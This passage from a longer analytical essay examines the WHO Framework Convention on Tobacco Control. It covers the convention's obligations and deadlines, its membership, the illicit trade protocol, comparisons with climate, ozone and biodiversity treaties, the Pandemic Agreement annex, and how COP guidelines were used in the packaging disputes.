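The poorer countries won very little money. Article 17 requires parties to promote "economically viable alternatives" for growers, workers and some sellers, but only "as appropriate". Under Article 26, each party pays for its own national programme, and the parties promote the use of existing channels to help developing countries. The COP was to review the available funding at its first session and consider whether to set up a voluntary global fund or another mechanism. PAHO reports that in November 2025 the COP reaffirmed that governments should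 rely on domestic funding as a core strategy for financing tobacco control in the long term.

### Duties with deadlines

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 2 June 2004* (2004), which approved the convention for the European Community, contains all 38 of its articles. Burci gives two reasons why so many of them concern domestic policy. An agreed international standard helps governments resist industry pressure, and a treaty obligation gives health ministers a stronger case when they ask the rest of the cabinet for money and support.

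Article 11, on packaging, has the most precise duties. Within three years of the convention entering into force for a party, that party must take effective measures to ensure that packets carry rotating health warnings in its main language or languages. The warnings "shall" cover at least 30 per cent of the main display areas, which is a requirement, and "should" cover at least half, which is a recommendation. They "may" include pictures. A country whose warnings cover 30 per cent of those areas therefore complies with the size rule, and anyone can check this by measuring a packet.

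By the same deadline, governments must prevent packaging descriptions that create the false impression that one tobacco product is less harmful than another. The article gives "light" and "mild" as terms that may do so.

Article 13 gives each party five years to ban tobacco advertising on radio and television and in print, or to restrict it if its constitution rules out a comprehensive ban. This deadline is harder to apply than the one for packets, because deciding whether a constitution prevents a ban takes legal judgement, while an inspector can simply measure a warning. The government concerned will usually be the first to make that judgement.

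Each party has its own deadlines. The deadlines for the first 40 parties were February 2008 for packaging and February 2010 for advertising. Malawi, the most recent country to join, had until 16 November 2026 to introduce its warnings and has until November 2028 to act on advertising.

Article 21 sets a third deadline. Within two years, each party must send its first report on how it is carrying out the convention, and the COP decides how often it must report after that.

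### Duties without deadlines

Several articles are binding but set no deadline for compliance. Article 8 requires effective measures to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places, but it does not specify whether a ventilated smoking room is enough. In federal countries, the national government must act where it has jurisdiction and must promote similar rules at other levels of government.

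Article 16 requires parties to prohibit tobacco sales to minors, with the age limit set at 18 or by national law, so it can differ between countries. Article 5 requires them to adopt a national tobacco control strategy and protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. Article 15 requires packets to carry markings that help officials trace their origin.

Under Article 9, the COP must propose guidelines for testing and regulating the contents of tobacco products, and each party must then adopt measures "where approved by competent national authorities". A government can therefore avoid acting if its own authorities do not approve.

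The language on taxes is weaker still. In Article 6 the parties recognise that higher prices are an effective way to reduce smoking, especially among young people, but the article preserves their "sovereign right" to set their own tax policies. They "should" take their health objectives into account, but ASIL concludes that the article creates no substantive obligation to raise prices. It requires them only to report their tax rates and trends in consumption.

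| Subject | What a party must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings (Article 11) | Cover at least 30 per cent of the main display areas | Three years |
| Advertising (Article 13) | Ban it, or restrict it if the constitution prevents a ban | Five years |
| First report (Article 21) | Send it to the COP | Two years |
| Smoke in indoor public places (Article 8) | Adopt effective protective measures | None |
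| Sales to minors (Article 16) | Prohibit them below the age set by law, or 18 | None |
| Product contents (Article 9) | Regulate them where national authorities approve | None |
| Help with quitting (Article 14) | Take effective measures and endeavour to set up programmes | None |
| Alternatives to tobacco farming (Article 17) | Promote them as appropriate | None |
| Liability (Article 19) | Consider legislation or promote existing laws | None |
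| Taxes (Article 6) | Report rates; a rise is optional | None for a rise |

### A hybrid convention

The tobacco convention is a hybrid of exact and open duties. The duties are broadly more exact where delegations already agreed before the negotiations. In 2000 they already agreed on labelling, which received the most exact rules. They did not agree on taxes, compensation or aid to growers, and the articles on those subjects require little.

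The strength of the evidence explains much less about what the convention fixed at once. The parties accepted in writing that price increases reduce tobacco use, yet they did not require any. Packet warnings were easier to agree on, probably because they cost governments almost nothing to introduce and leave finance ministries' powers alone.

Advertising fits the pattern less neatly. It was among the most disputed subjects, but the treaty still set a deadline for it, because the exception dealt with the specific legal problem some governments had. The others could accept a strong rule without waiting for them. A similar exception would not have worked for taxes, because any government can object to a minimum tax, and exempting those that did would have left no rule.

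The specific duties also made the treaty less dependent on protocols. A country that joined had to change its cigarette packets within three years, whether or not a protocol followed. The treaty requires the parties to consider a protocol on advertising that crosses borders, but they have to act on advertising at home even without one.

### Reservations, withdrawal and disputes

Some countries, including the United States, opposed the ban on reservations in Article 30. They argued that without reservations it would be practically impossible to get approval from their legislatures. Most other delegations thought they had already compromised enough in the text, and the ban stayed.

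Governments can still attach declarations explaining how they understand the treaty. The Dutch government's treaty register lists twelve parties with declarations or other statements. Some are uncontroversial, such as China's commitment to keep out tobacco vending machines, which the treaty invites parties to make. Guatemala declared that its confidentiality laws would apply to disclosure of the industry's advertising spending. The Czech Republic declared in 2012 that the COP's guidelines did not directly create legal obligations. When it also commented on dealings with the tobacco industry, Uruguay replied that a declaration could not release a party from its duties, and the Czech government agreed.

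Azerbaijan went further, declaring that it would not apply any of the convention in its relations with Armenia. This looks much like a reservation, but the register lists no objection to it. The ban on reservations has kept parties from openly dropping articles, but it relies on other governments to object when a declaration goes too far.

A party that has been bound by the convention for two years can leave by giving a year's notice, and it leaves any protocol at the same time. The Dutch register showed no withdrawals as of August 2026.

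Article 27 requires parties that disagree about what the convention requires to negotiate or use some other peaceful means. A party can also accept compulsory arbitration in advance, under procedures that the COP must adopt by consensus. Burci wrote in 2020 that no party had done so, but the UN's official record of the treaty shows that Belgium did in 2005. Azerbaijan also accepted arbitration, in slightly different words. Viet Nam declared that it would agree to arbitration only case by case.

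Because so few governments have accepted compulsory arbitration, the convention offers no practical way to force one into it for failing to comply. Burci suspects that the negotiators intended this. Governments with economic interests at stake could take their disputes to trade or investment tribunals, which they expected to be more sympathetic. The cases that they and the companies later lost suggest that they miscalculated, at least for tobacco.

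### Entry into force

The convention opened for signature in Geneva on 16 June 2003, and Norway signed it and gave its formal consent that day. The UN's record shows 38 of the required 40 ratifications or equivalent acts by 26 November 2004. Armenia and Ghana supplied the last two on 29 November, and the convention entered into force 90 days later.

The treaty needed 40 parties to take effect, a low threshold given that 168 states and organisations had signed it. Any 40 would do, so no large producer or exporter could block it by staying out. The first 40 included India, Japan, Mexico, Pakistan, France and Canada, and many small states such as Palau, Nauru and the Cook Islands. China ratified in 2005, after the first 40, and Russia, which had not signed, joined in 2008.

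The dates also give some support to the argument that a standing conference encourages states to join early. The first COP met in February 2006, and the treaty bound a new party 90 days after it deposited its papers. Fourteen states deposited theirs in the first eight days of November 2005, in time to be parties by 6 February. Only four more did so in the rest of November. The most likely explanation is that governments wanted to take part in the first meeting as full members, although some may have happened to finish their national procedures then.

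### Members and absentees

The convention has 183 parties, covering more than 90 per cent of the world's population, according to its secretariat. Malawi is the most recent party, having joined in August 2023. The European Commission's *Overview of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* still listed 183 parties in its September 2026 update.

Six states have signed but not ratified: Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States. The United States signed on 10 May 2004, but President George W. Bush's administration did not send the treaty to the Senate, where approval requires a two-thirds vote. Other governments made concessions on advertising to suit the American constitution and then adopted the treaty without American ratification. They could do without it because most of the treaty's duties are domestic. Brazil's packet warnings work just as well if the United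 States has none. The absence of the United States would have hurt the other parties more under a rule that companies could escape by moving their business there.

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO. This did not cancel its signature of the convention, which was open to all members of the United Nations as well as members of WHO.

Indonesia is the largest country that has neither signed nor joined the convention. The Dominican Republic, Eritrea, Monaco, Somalia and South Sudan have also done neither. But a country outside the convention can adopt the same policies or stricter ones. In June 2026 Indonesia's health ministry was drafting rules for plain packaging of cigarettes and e-cigarettes, which Article 11 does not require, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia plans standardized cigarette packaging to curb youth smoking* (2026). Indonesia already required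 graphic health warnings. The new rules fell under a 2024 national health law, and officials planned to give companies up to 12 months to comply.

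## How protocols are added and how long they take

Any party to the tobacco convention can propose a protocol. Article 33 requires the secretariat to send the text to all parties at least six months before the COP session that will consider it, which gives health ministries time to consult colleagues in finance, customs and justice. The COP must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, it can adopt the protocol by a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting.

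Abstentions do not count, so this majority can be fewer than half of the parties. If 140 of the 183 parties attended and 20 of them abstained, 90 votes would be enough. The COP has not yet voted on a protocol, because it adopted the only one by consensus.

Bettcher points out in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and Protocol* that a party to the convention must carry out all of it and may not pick among its articles. Protocols are optional and need separate ratification. The parties that ratify a protocol run it themselves at a Meeting of the Parties (MOP), which is separate from the COP.

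Each protocol also sets its own condition for entry into force, which makes it easier to bring into force than an amendment. Protocols and amendments need the same majority in the COP, but an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties (122 of the present 183) have accepted it, while the illicit trade protocol needed 40 ratifications. A minority of parties can therefore go ahead with stricter rules, but states outside the convention, such as Indonesia and the United States, cannot join them.

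### Why smuggling came first

According to the working group's report of April 2000, the World Health Assembly's original mandate covered the convention and "possible related protocols", but it named no subjects for the protocols. At the group's first meeting, in October 1999, several countries wanted protocols only on subjects where governments already agreed. *From public health to international law* also mentions a proposal to choose subjects by their effect on public health, their feasibility and the need for international action.

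Smuggling did well on all three. Smuggled cigarettes are cheap because they are untaxed, so they weaken the effect of a tax rise on smoking. Finance ministries wanted the lost revenue back, which made an agreement feasible. The protocol's preamble, reproduced on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv, says the profits also fund transnational crime, so interior ministries had a reason to support the protocol too.

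The way the trade worked made the need for international action clear. A manufacturer can export cigarettes without paying tax in the country where it made them. A shipment could leave the factory legally, cross several borders under customs supervision and disappear before it reached its declared destination. Officials there might not know it was due, and officials in the exporting country had no reason to look for it.

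There was also fairly good evidence of the scale. The article's estimate of 303 billion missing cigarettes in 1997 came from trade statistics. An internal British American Tobacco document from 1993 put "duty non-paid" sales, a term often used in industry documents for contraband, at nearly 6 per cent of the 5.4 trillion cigarettes sold worldwide, or about 320 billion. The two figures are for different years and neither is precise, but campaigners and a leading manufacturer had reached similar estimates.

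Finally, the parties had already accepted the protocol's aim in Article 15 of the convention, which obliges them to take effective measures against smuggling, illicit manufacturing and counterfeiting. The European Commission (2013) cites both this article and Article 33 as the basis for the protocol.

### Five years of negotiation

At its first session, in February 2006, the COP asked experts to outline two possible protocols, one on illicit trade and the other on cross-border advertising. In July 2007 it opened negotiations on illicit trade alone. The negotiating body, open to all parties, met five times between February 2008 and April 2012, and the COP adopted the text in Seoul on 12 November 2012.

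The parties therefore spent longer on this one subject than governments had spent on the whole convention, which took less than three and a half years from the first meeting of the working group to the final session. This suggests that smaller pieces are not necessarily quicker to negotiate. In the convention, a government could accept a general duty to take "effective measures" without knowing what it would have to buy or change. For the protocol, it had to agree on what codes to put on cigarette packets, who would hold the data and which offences could lead to extradition. Health officials needed customs officers, police and prosecutors to help settle these points, and the text had to fit with existing treaties on customs and organised crime.

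### Licences, codes and shared information

The Secretariat of the WHO FCTC's *Parties to the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* summarizes the protocol in three parts: measures to secure the supply chain, law enforcement, and international cooperation.

Licensing is the basis for the other controls. Under Article 6, a party must prohibit making, importing or exporting tobacco products, or the machinery for making them, without a licence or equivalent approval. It must also try to license wholesalers, transporters, retailers and larger growers where it considers this appropriate. Licensing lets officials know who is in the business, and legal companies have a reason to obey the rules because they could lose their licences. Companies must also check their customers and watch for orders larger than the intended market could absorb.

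Article 8 covers tracking, which means following a product forward along its route, and tracing, which means working back from a seized packet to the point where it left the legal trade. Each party must require a unique, secure code on every packet of cigarettes within five years of the protocol taking effect for that party, and on other tobacco products within ten. Officials can use the code to look up details such as the factory, the date and place of manufacture, the first customer, and the country where the manufacturer intended the packet to be sold.

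Suppose police in one country find a lorry full of untaxed cigarettes made in a second country for sale in a third. Without codes, the manufacturer can say that it sold them legally and knows nothing more. Codes let the police look up the first buyer, the planned route and any later buyers on record, and ask the other two countries where the goods went missing. The request goes through a central contact point that links the national systems and is based at the convention's secretariat. If several seized loads lead back to the same buyer, officials can investigate that buyer and stop the manufacturer from supplying it.

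This works only if the countries along the route have systems that can exchange data. It also does little against a secret factory that puts no codes on its packets or copies genuine ones, although an inspector can at least tell from a missing or duplicate code that the packet is illegal.

Article 20 covers wider information sharing. Parties report totals for seizures, production and trade, along with the methods smugglers use to hide their goods. Other articles provide for help with investigations, joint training and extradition.

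Much of this was in the 2000 article, which had proposed licences, serial numbers, a record of each distributor and exporter, and stronger penalties. Experts knew roughly what the protocol should contain 12 years before the COP adopted it, and most of the delay came from getting governments to accept it.

### Slow ratification and missing members

The protocol then took almost six years to enter into force. According to the official treaty record, the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, it did so on 25 September 2018, 90 days after the 40th ratification. The convention had also needed 40 ratifications but received them in 18 months. Nicaragua was the first state to ratify the protocol, in December 2013, and the United Kingdom was the 40th, on 27 June 2018.

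Ten states joined in the month from 5 June to 6 July 2018, including India, Brazil and Pakistan. The first MOP was due in October, and a state had to deposit its papers by about 10 July to take part as a full member. As with the convention, wanting to take part in the first meeting was probably one reason so many states joined at that time.

The protocol has gained only 15 parties since January 2020. Albania joined as the 73rd party on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products*. Two fifths of the convention's parties now belong to the protocol. Eighteen states have signed but not ratified it, including China, the world's largest cigarette producer, and South Korea, which hosted the session where it was adopted.

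Japan, Russia, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates are parties to the convention but have neither signed nor joined the protocol. The European Union has joined the protocol, but eight of its 27 member states, including Italy, Ireland and Romania, have not joined individually.

These gaps matter more than gaps in the convention's membership, because a tracing request fails at the first country that keeps no records or will not share them. Smugglers can also choose routes through such countries.

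The protocol does not give countries outside it a strong reason to join, either. A country that joins must spend money on licensing and data systems, while other countries collect part of the extra tax revenue. Parties may require the tobacco industry to pay some of the cost, but a poor country still needs trained officials to run the systems.

### What the meetings of the parties have reported

The MOP has met four times, in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it adopted the Panama Declaration, which asked the secretariat to help parties with technical assistance and fundraising. GATC (2025), an alliance of campaign groups, reported that civil society had welcomed the declaration but recognised that "major gaps" remained in how parties were carrying out the protocol.

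Sixty parties attended the fourth session in Geneva on 24–26 November 2025. The press release *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation* (LSW Life Science World, 2025) said that about 11 per cent of the world tobacco market is illicit and that ending the illicit trade could raise an extra 47.4 billion US dollars a year in tax. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Geneva Meeting Boosts Action Against Illicit Tobacco*, the parties agreed to collect and analyse data on seizures, set up working groups on research and good practice, and monitor licence fees better.

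These decisions are mostly about gathering information and organising work, and they do not report a fall in smuggling. One of them, the Meeting of the Parties' *Evidence-based research (Article 6.5 of the Protocol)* (2025), concerns research into which ingredients and materials governments could control to stop illegal manufacture. One such material is acetate tow, the fibre in cigarette filters, which only a few companies make. The protocol set this research for September 2023, five years after it entered into force, and the parties were still working on it in late 2025.

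*Controlling the Supply Chain for Key Inputs to Cigarette Manufacturing*, an October 2026 report from Economics for Health, a research group at Johns Hopkins University, draws on a literature review and interviews with officials from seven of the 73 parties, across four regions. It found that governments used licences, audits, taxes on materials and tracking systems, but their efforts were largely limited and inconsistent. The sample is small, but the finding fits what campaigners had told the MOP a year earlier.

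The European Union should be one of the easier places to make such controls work, since it has a common customs law and more money than most parties. But its auditors concluded in 2026 that fragmented enforcement and uncoordinated policies were failing to stem the illegal trade, as reported by Sassmannshausen (2026), in *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks*. The audit examined the EU's policies, so it is only indirect evidence about the protocol. Joossens and Roman (2026), in *A wake-up call for the EU*, see it as a possible turning point. They recall that the same auditors criticised EU subsidies for tobacco growing in 1994, and that the EU began to phase them out a decade later. (Joossens also wrote the 2000 article on possible protocols.)

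The difference between the 6 per cent of the early 1990s and the present 11 per cent does not show that the protocol has failed. The estimates from the 1990s mostly captured legally made cigarettes that had vanished from international trade, and left out most counterfeits and other illegal production, which by one estimate already exceeded 50 billion cigarettes a year in China alone. The protocol has also been in force for only eight years, and the deadline for codes on cigarette packets passed in 2023 for its first members. So far there is evidence that many parties have not carried it out fully, but hardly any on how well it works where they have.

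### The protocols that never came

The table compares the 2000 article's proposals on its eight subjects with what governments did.

| Subject | Proposal in 2000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and taxes | Tax of at least 70 per cent of the retail price | Article 6 leaves rates to each party |
| Smuggling | Licences, tracking and stronger penalties | Protocol adopted in 2012 |
| Duty-free sales | End them | Article 6 allows parties to restrict or ban them |
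| Advertising and sponsorship | A worldwide ban in stages | Article 13 requires a ban, with an exception for constitutional limits |
| Toxic contents | Common tests and maximum levels | Articles 9 and 10 require national rules on testing and disclosure |
| Packaging | Warnings on at least 25 per cent of the two largest surfaces | Article 11 requires at least 30 per cent of the main display areas |
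| Tobacco farming | No subsidies, and help to change crops | Article 17 promotes alternatives |
| Information sharing | Possibly a new centre with its own funding | Articles 20 to 22 require cooperation, and parties report to the COP |

Packaging needed no protocol because the convention itself required larger warnings than the article had asked for. The same is partly true of advertising. Governments therefore left less undone than a list of missing protocols suggests, because they moved some of the subjects into the convention during negotiations.

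The disputes over taxes and farming that kept strict obligations out of the convention continued afterwards. To get around the tax problem, the 2000 article had suggested setting the tax as a percentage of the retail price and giving low-tax countries longer to reach that percentage. This would have avoided a single world price. But a country that taxed cigarettes lightly, or hardly taxed some products at all, as India did with the cheap hand-rolled cigarettes called bidis, would still have had to make large changes on a timetable set by others.

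Many of the subjects also needed little cooperation between countries. A government can test cigarettes or help its farmers without waiting for other countries, so a new treaty would have added little to what advice or money could provide. The COP could adopt implementation guidelines on such subjects far more easily than it could negotiate another protocol. The smuggling protocol is unlikely to have encouraged another attempt, since it took more than a decade to negotiate and bring into force, and most parties to the convention still have not joined it.

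The lack of a protocol on cross-border advertising is harder to explain, because the problem is international and Article 13 says that parties "shall consider" one. A similar clause on genetically modified organisms in the Convention on Biological Diversity led to the Cartagena Protocol.

The difference is probably that a protocol on tobacco advertising would have added less than one on modified seeds. Seed importers wanted a procedure for approving or refusing shipments, which would work only if exporters followed it. Article 13 already requires each party that bans tobacco advertising at home to ban the advertising it sends abroad too, as far as its law and technology allow. If every party did this, most of the remaining cross-border advertising would come from states outside the convention, which could not join a protocol.

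### How other treaties compare

The tobacco protocol was not unusually slow. The table shows how many years passed between the parent treaty's entry into force and the later treaty's, divided into the years before and after governments adopted the later treaty.

| Parent treaty, in force | Later treaty, in force | Before adoption | After adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, September 1988 | Montreal Protocol, January 1989 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
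| Climate, March 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, February 2005 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Climate, March 1994 | Paris Agreement, November 2016 | 21.7 | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Biodiversity, December 1993 | Cartagena Protocol, September 2003 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Biodiversity, December 1993 | Nagoya Protocol, October 2014 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Tobacco, February 2005 | Illicit trade protocol, September 2018 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 13.6 |

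The first protocols under the climate, biodiversity and tobacco conventions each took about 10 to 14 years. The break-even point in the earlier worked example was about 11 years, so delays of this length can decide whether a framework is worth choosing. The example is too pessimistic for tobacco, because the convention's duties were much stronger than those assumed in the example.

The table also makes the method look faster than it is, because it can include only protocols that exist. Seven of the eight subjects proposed for tobacco protocols in 2000 have none, so the table has no figure for them.

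### Why the ozone protocol was fast

The ozone gap of just over three months is partly a coincidence of timing. Governments were slow to ratify the parent treaty, which contained few duties, and many states then joined it and the Montreal Protocol at about the same time. The protocol was adopted in September 1987, a year before the parent treaty took effect, so the minus sign in the table is correct. Counting from the adoption of the parent treaty is fairer. On that basis, the ozone protocol took 3.8 years to enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on climate 12.8, and the tobacco protocol 15.3.

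Ozone was still by far the fastest, and much of the reason is that only two years separated the convention and the protocol. The conference that adopted the convention in March 1985 also asked for further work on a protocol on CFCs. Diplomats who had already discussed possible controls continued their talks without waiting for the convention to enter into force or for a first COP. In May 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The protocol did not depend on proof of the cause, but the news made further delay harder to defend.

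The industry was also easier to deal with than most. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The United States had banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and American producers preferred international limits to stricter rules that applied only to them. Some of these companies expected to sell the substitutes. Cigarette companies have no comparable product that would let them support the end of smoking, although some now claim that e-cigarettes are one.

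The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on states to join by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a state that stayed out risked losing supplies and customers. The illicit trade protocol has no similar penalty for staying out. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Its first targets were modest, requiring industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties could tighten these targets later through a special adjustment procedure.

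### Kyoto, Paris and the choice of threshold

The climate convention's parties started work on a protocol at their first conference in 1995 and finished it in Kyoto in 1997. Two thirds of the delay came afterwards. The protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 per cent. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, Russia gained a veto, because the remaining industrialised countries accounted for only about 47 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect three months later.

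A threshold like this prevents a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most, but it also lets a few of those states block the treaty. The illicit trade protocol, like the tobacco convention, could take effect once any 40 states had joined, so it did so without China or the United States. With a threshold based on cigarette production, it would probably still not be in force.

The table includes the Paris Agreement, although it is not called a protocol. In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", deliberately leaving the choice open. The agreement works like a protocol in most respects. Only parties to the climate convention can join it, it uses the convention's institutions, and a state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement.

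The Paris Agreement's content is closer to a framework's, however. Each government sets its own target for emissions and must report on it, but has no legal duty to achieve it. This helps explain why the agreement took effect in less than 11 months. Paris was also a second attempt, after Kyoto had failed to cover most of the world's emissions. Kyoto is therefore the better measure of how long the climate convention took to produce its first specific duties. If Paris counts as a protocol, it suggests that ratification is quick when governments do not have to give up much.

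### A treaty waiting for its annex

WHO's member states recently tried a different order. On 20 May 2025, after three years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement but left its most disputed subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to an annex. Under such a system, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

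Under Article 12, participating manufacturers must give WHO rapid access in a pandemic emergency to a targeted 20 per cent of their production of the relevant products as they make them ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). They must donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. The annex still has to settle which pathogens the system covers, who may use the data and on what terms, and when companies' duties begin.

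The tobacco convention allows only technical and administrative annexes, but the PABS annex will contain the pandemic agreement's main commercial terms. Unlike with a protocol, states cannot join the agreement and stay out of the annex. The World Health Assembly (2025) noted in its resolution that the agreement would open for signature only after the Assembly had adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, which Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* warned could take years.

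Developing countries have good reason to want the agreement tied to the annex. If the agreement had started without it, they might have shared their samples and then waited a decade or more for a protocol on vaccines that richer countries could decline to join. But tying them together has put the whole treaty on hold, including its less controversial duties on health workers, research and supply chains. Under the tobacco convention, governments could start changing cigarette packets while they were still negotiating over smuggling.

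Governments have already missed their first deadline for the annex. They began work in July 2025 and meant to finish in time for the May 2026 Assembly. On 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two models now under discussion. The African countries propose a "federated" system, in which the country that supplies a sample would keep control of the material and raw data, and users would take on binding duties early. The European Union's "hybrid" system would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and give each sample a permanent identifier, like the code on a cigarette packet.

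The main dispute is over contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would link access to enforceable benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict duties on every user from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to get the data elsewhere. The May 2026 decision partly adopted the developing countries' position by requiring negotiators to produce legally binding contracts, without specifying their terms.

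Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that by September 2026 negotiators had still not agreed on a definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Delegates told him that positions were converging and that they saw no reason to rush. At the next session, in November, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, repeated that access and benefits were "two inseparable pillars". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged governments to accept an imperfect agreement and strengthen it later, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. This is the usual argument for a framework, but it appeals less to countries that expect to have less bargaining power once the treaty is in force.

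That session ended on 13 November without an agreed annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the new target. Even if governments meet that target and then ratify as quickly as the first 40 parties to the tobacco convention did, the Pandemic Agreement will not enter into force before late 2028.

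## How the parties make rules between treaties

The tobacco convention's parties have adopted only one protocol, but they have made rules in other ways since 2006. Article 23 lets the COP take "the decisions necessary to promote its effective implementation", and no parliament has to ratify them. The COP met every year from 2006 to 2008 and has met roughly every two years since. According to *WHO FCTC governance framework* (Flintoff, Kapa and colleagues, 2019), it can adopt guidelines, commission technical reports and set up groups to work between sessions. Article 7 requires it to propose guidelines for Articles 8 to 13, which contain much of the detail that other treaties put in protocols.

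### From a general duty to a smoke-free bar

Article 8 calls for effective measures against tobacco smoke indoors but leaves open whether a bar can comply by putting its smokers in a ventilated room, the solution cigarette companies preferred. At its first session, in February 2006, the COP asked for guidelines on this article. A working group of parties drafted them between sessions, as happened with every later set. The officials in these groups usually come from countries with an interest in the subject, and other governments can comment before the text reaches the COP.

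The COP negotiates in two committees that meet at the same time. Committee A normally handles treaty and technical matters, and Committee B handles budgets and institutions. The WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 6* (2025), a daily bulletin from the November 2025 session, describes how one committee handled a party's proposed decision on tobacco's environmental harm. After hearing the other delegations, the chair produced a compromise text. The parties amended it over two more meetings, and the committee approved it and sent it to the full conference. Regional groups met each morning to agree on what to say. If parties propose too many amendments to a text, a smaller drafting group works on it separately.

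The COP adopts the result by consensus. It can vote, and it suspends the voting rights of parties that stay behind on their dues, but it made every decision at the 2025 session without a vote, according to *COP11* (2025) by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group.

The COP adopted the Article 8 guidelines in Bangkok in July 2007, only 17 months after asking for them. The guidelines reject ventilation and separate smoking rooms, because no level of exposure to smoke is safe, and call for indoor spaces to be completely smoke-free. They define an indoor space as one with a roof or one or more walls. They also give each party five years to protect everyone, a deadline that Article 8 lacks, and recommend heavier fines for businesses than for individual smokers.

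Each country then has to pass its own law, because the guidelines do not apply directly to bars. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American campaign group, counted at least 79 countries with comprehensive smoke-free laws in March 2026, including every country in South America. By that count, fewer than half of the convention's 183 parties have one. Japan was already a party when the COP adopted the guidelines, but its current law, fully in force since 2020, allows restaurants to build enclosed smoking rooms and exempts many small bars and restaurants.

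Finally, each government reports its law to the secretariat, which publishes the report. This may embarrass a government that still allows smoking rooms, but it has no other consequence.

### What the guidelines add and how far they bind

The COP has adopted eight sets of guidelines. The table gives one example of what each adds to the treaty.

| Article | Adopted | Example of what the guidelines add |
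|---|---|---|
| 5.3, industry influence | 2008 | Limits on officials' contacts with tobacco companies |
| 6, taxes | 2014 | Regular tax rises that take account of inflation and incomes |
| 8, smoke | 2007 | No indoor smoking rooms |
| 9 and 10, contents and disclosure | 2010, extended in 2012 and 2016 | Limits or bans on ingredients that make tobacco taste better |
| 11, packaging | 2008 | Warnings on more than half of the packet; plain packaging as an option |
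| 12, public education | 2010 | Testing of campaigns before and after they run |
| 13, advertising | 2008 | A ban on displaying tobacco in shops |
| 14, help with quitting | 2010 | Telephone advice lines and brief advice from health workers |

In 2024 the COP added specific guidelines on cross-border advertising and on tobacco in films and other entertainment. Because the parties chose guidelines instead of a protocol, the guidelines took effect immediately but create no new duty.

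Guidelines are not a treaty and mostly set out what a party "should" do, but they can still affect what the treaty means. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a COP decision can be such an agreement, even if the parties adopted it by consensus, provided they agreed in substance on the interpretation.

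The argument works better for some guidelines than for others. "Effective measures" in Article 8 is vague, and the parties have explained in the guidelines what they think is effective, so a government that relies on ventilation has a weak case. But Article 11 does not mention plain packaging, and its guidelines only ask parties to consider it, so a country that keeps branded packets breaks no rule. Governments have used the guidelines mostly to defend strict laws. Bettcher and colleagues say that this has worked, and that the guidelines have legal significance because the parties adopted them.

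### The packaging disputes

In the disputes over packaging, tribunals used the guidelines mainly as evidence that a policy was reasonable. The clearest example is the dispute over two rules that Uruguay introduced in 2008 and 2009. One limited each brand to a single version, so Philip Morris had to stop selling all but one type of Marlboro. The other enlarged health warnings from 50 to 80 per cent of the front and back of the packet.

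Philip Morris brought a claim under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. It argued that Uruguay's rules took away the value of its brands and that the government had no good evidence for them. Uruguay had not done its own study of 80 per cent warnings. WHO and the convention's secretariat sent the tribunal a brief on the research.

In July 2016 the tribunal rejected all the claims and ordered the company to pay seven million dollars towards Uruguay's legal costs. It accepted that a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence gathered through the convention without repeating the research. This may be the guidelines' greatest benefit to small countries, since few health ministries can afford the studies a tobacco company would demand.

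One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule, pointing out that neither the convention nor its guidelines called for it and that no other country had such a rule. The majority upheld the rule, but a government that goes further than the guidelines has less existing evidence to rely on.

Australia went further than Uruguay. Since December 2012 it has required all cigarettes to be sold in drab brown packets with the brand name in a standard typeface. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company challenged the law under another investment treaty. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 because the company had restructured its ownership to gain the treaty's protection when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal did not rule on the packaging law itself, so the case deserves less weight than it is sometimes given.

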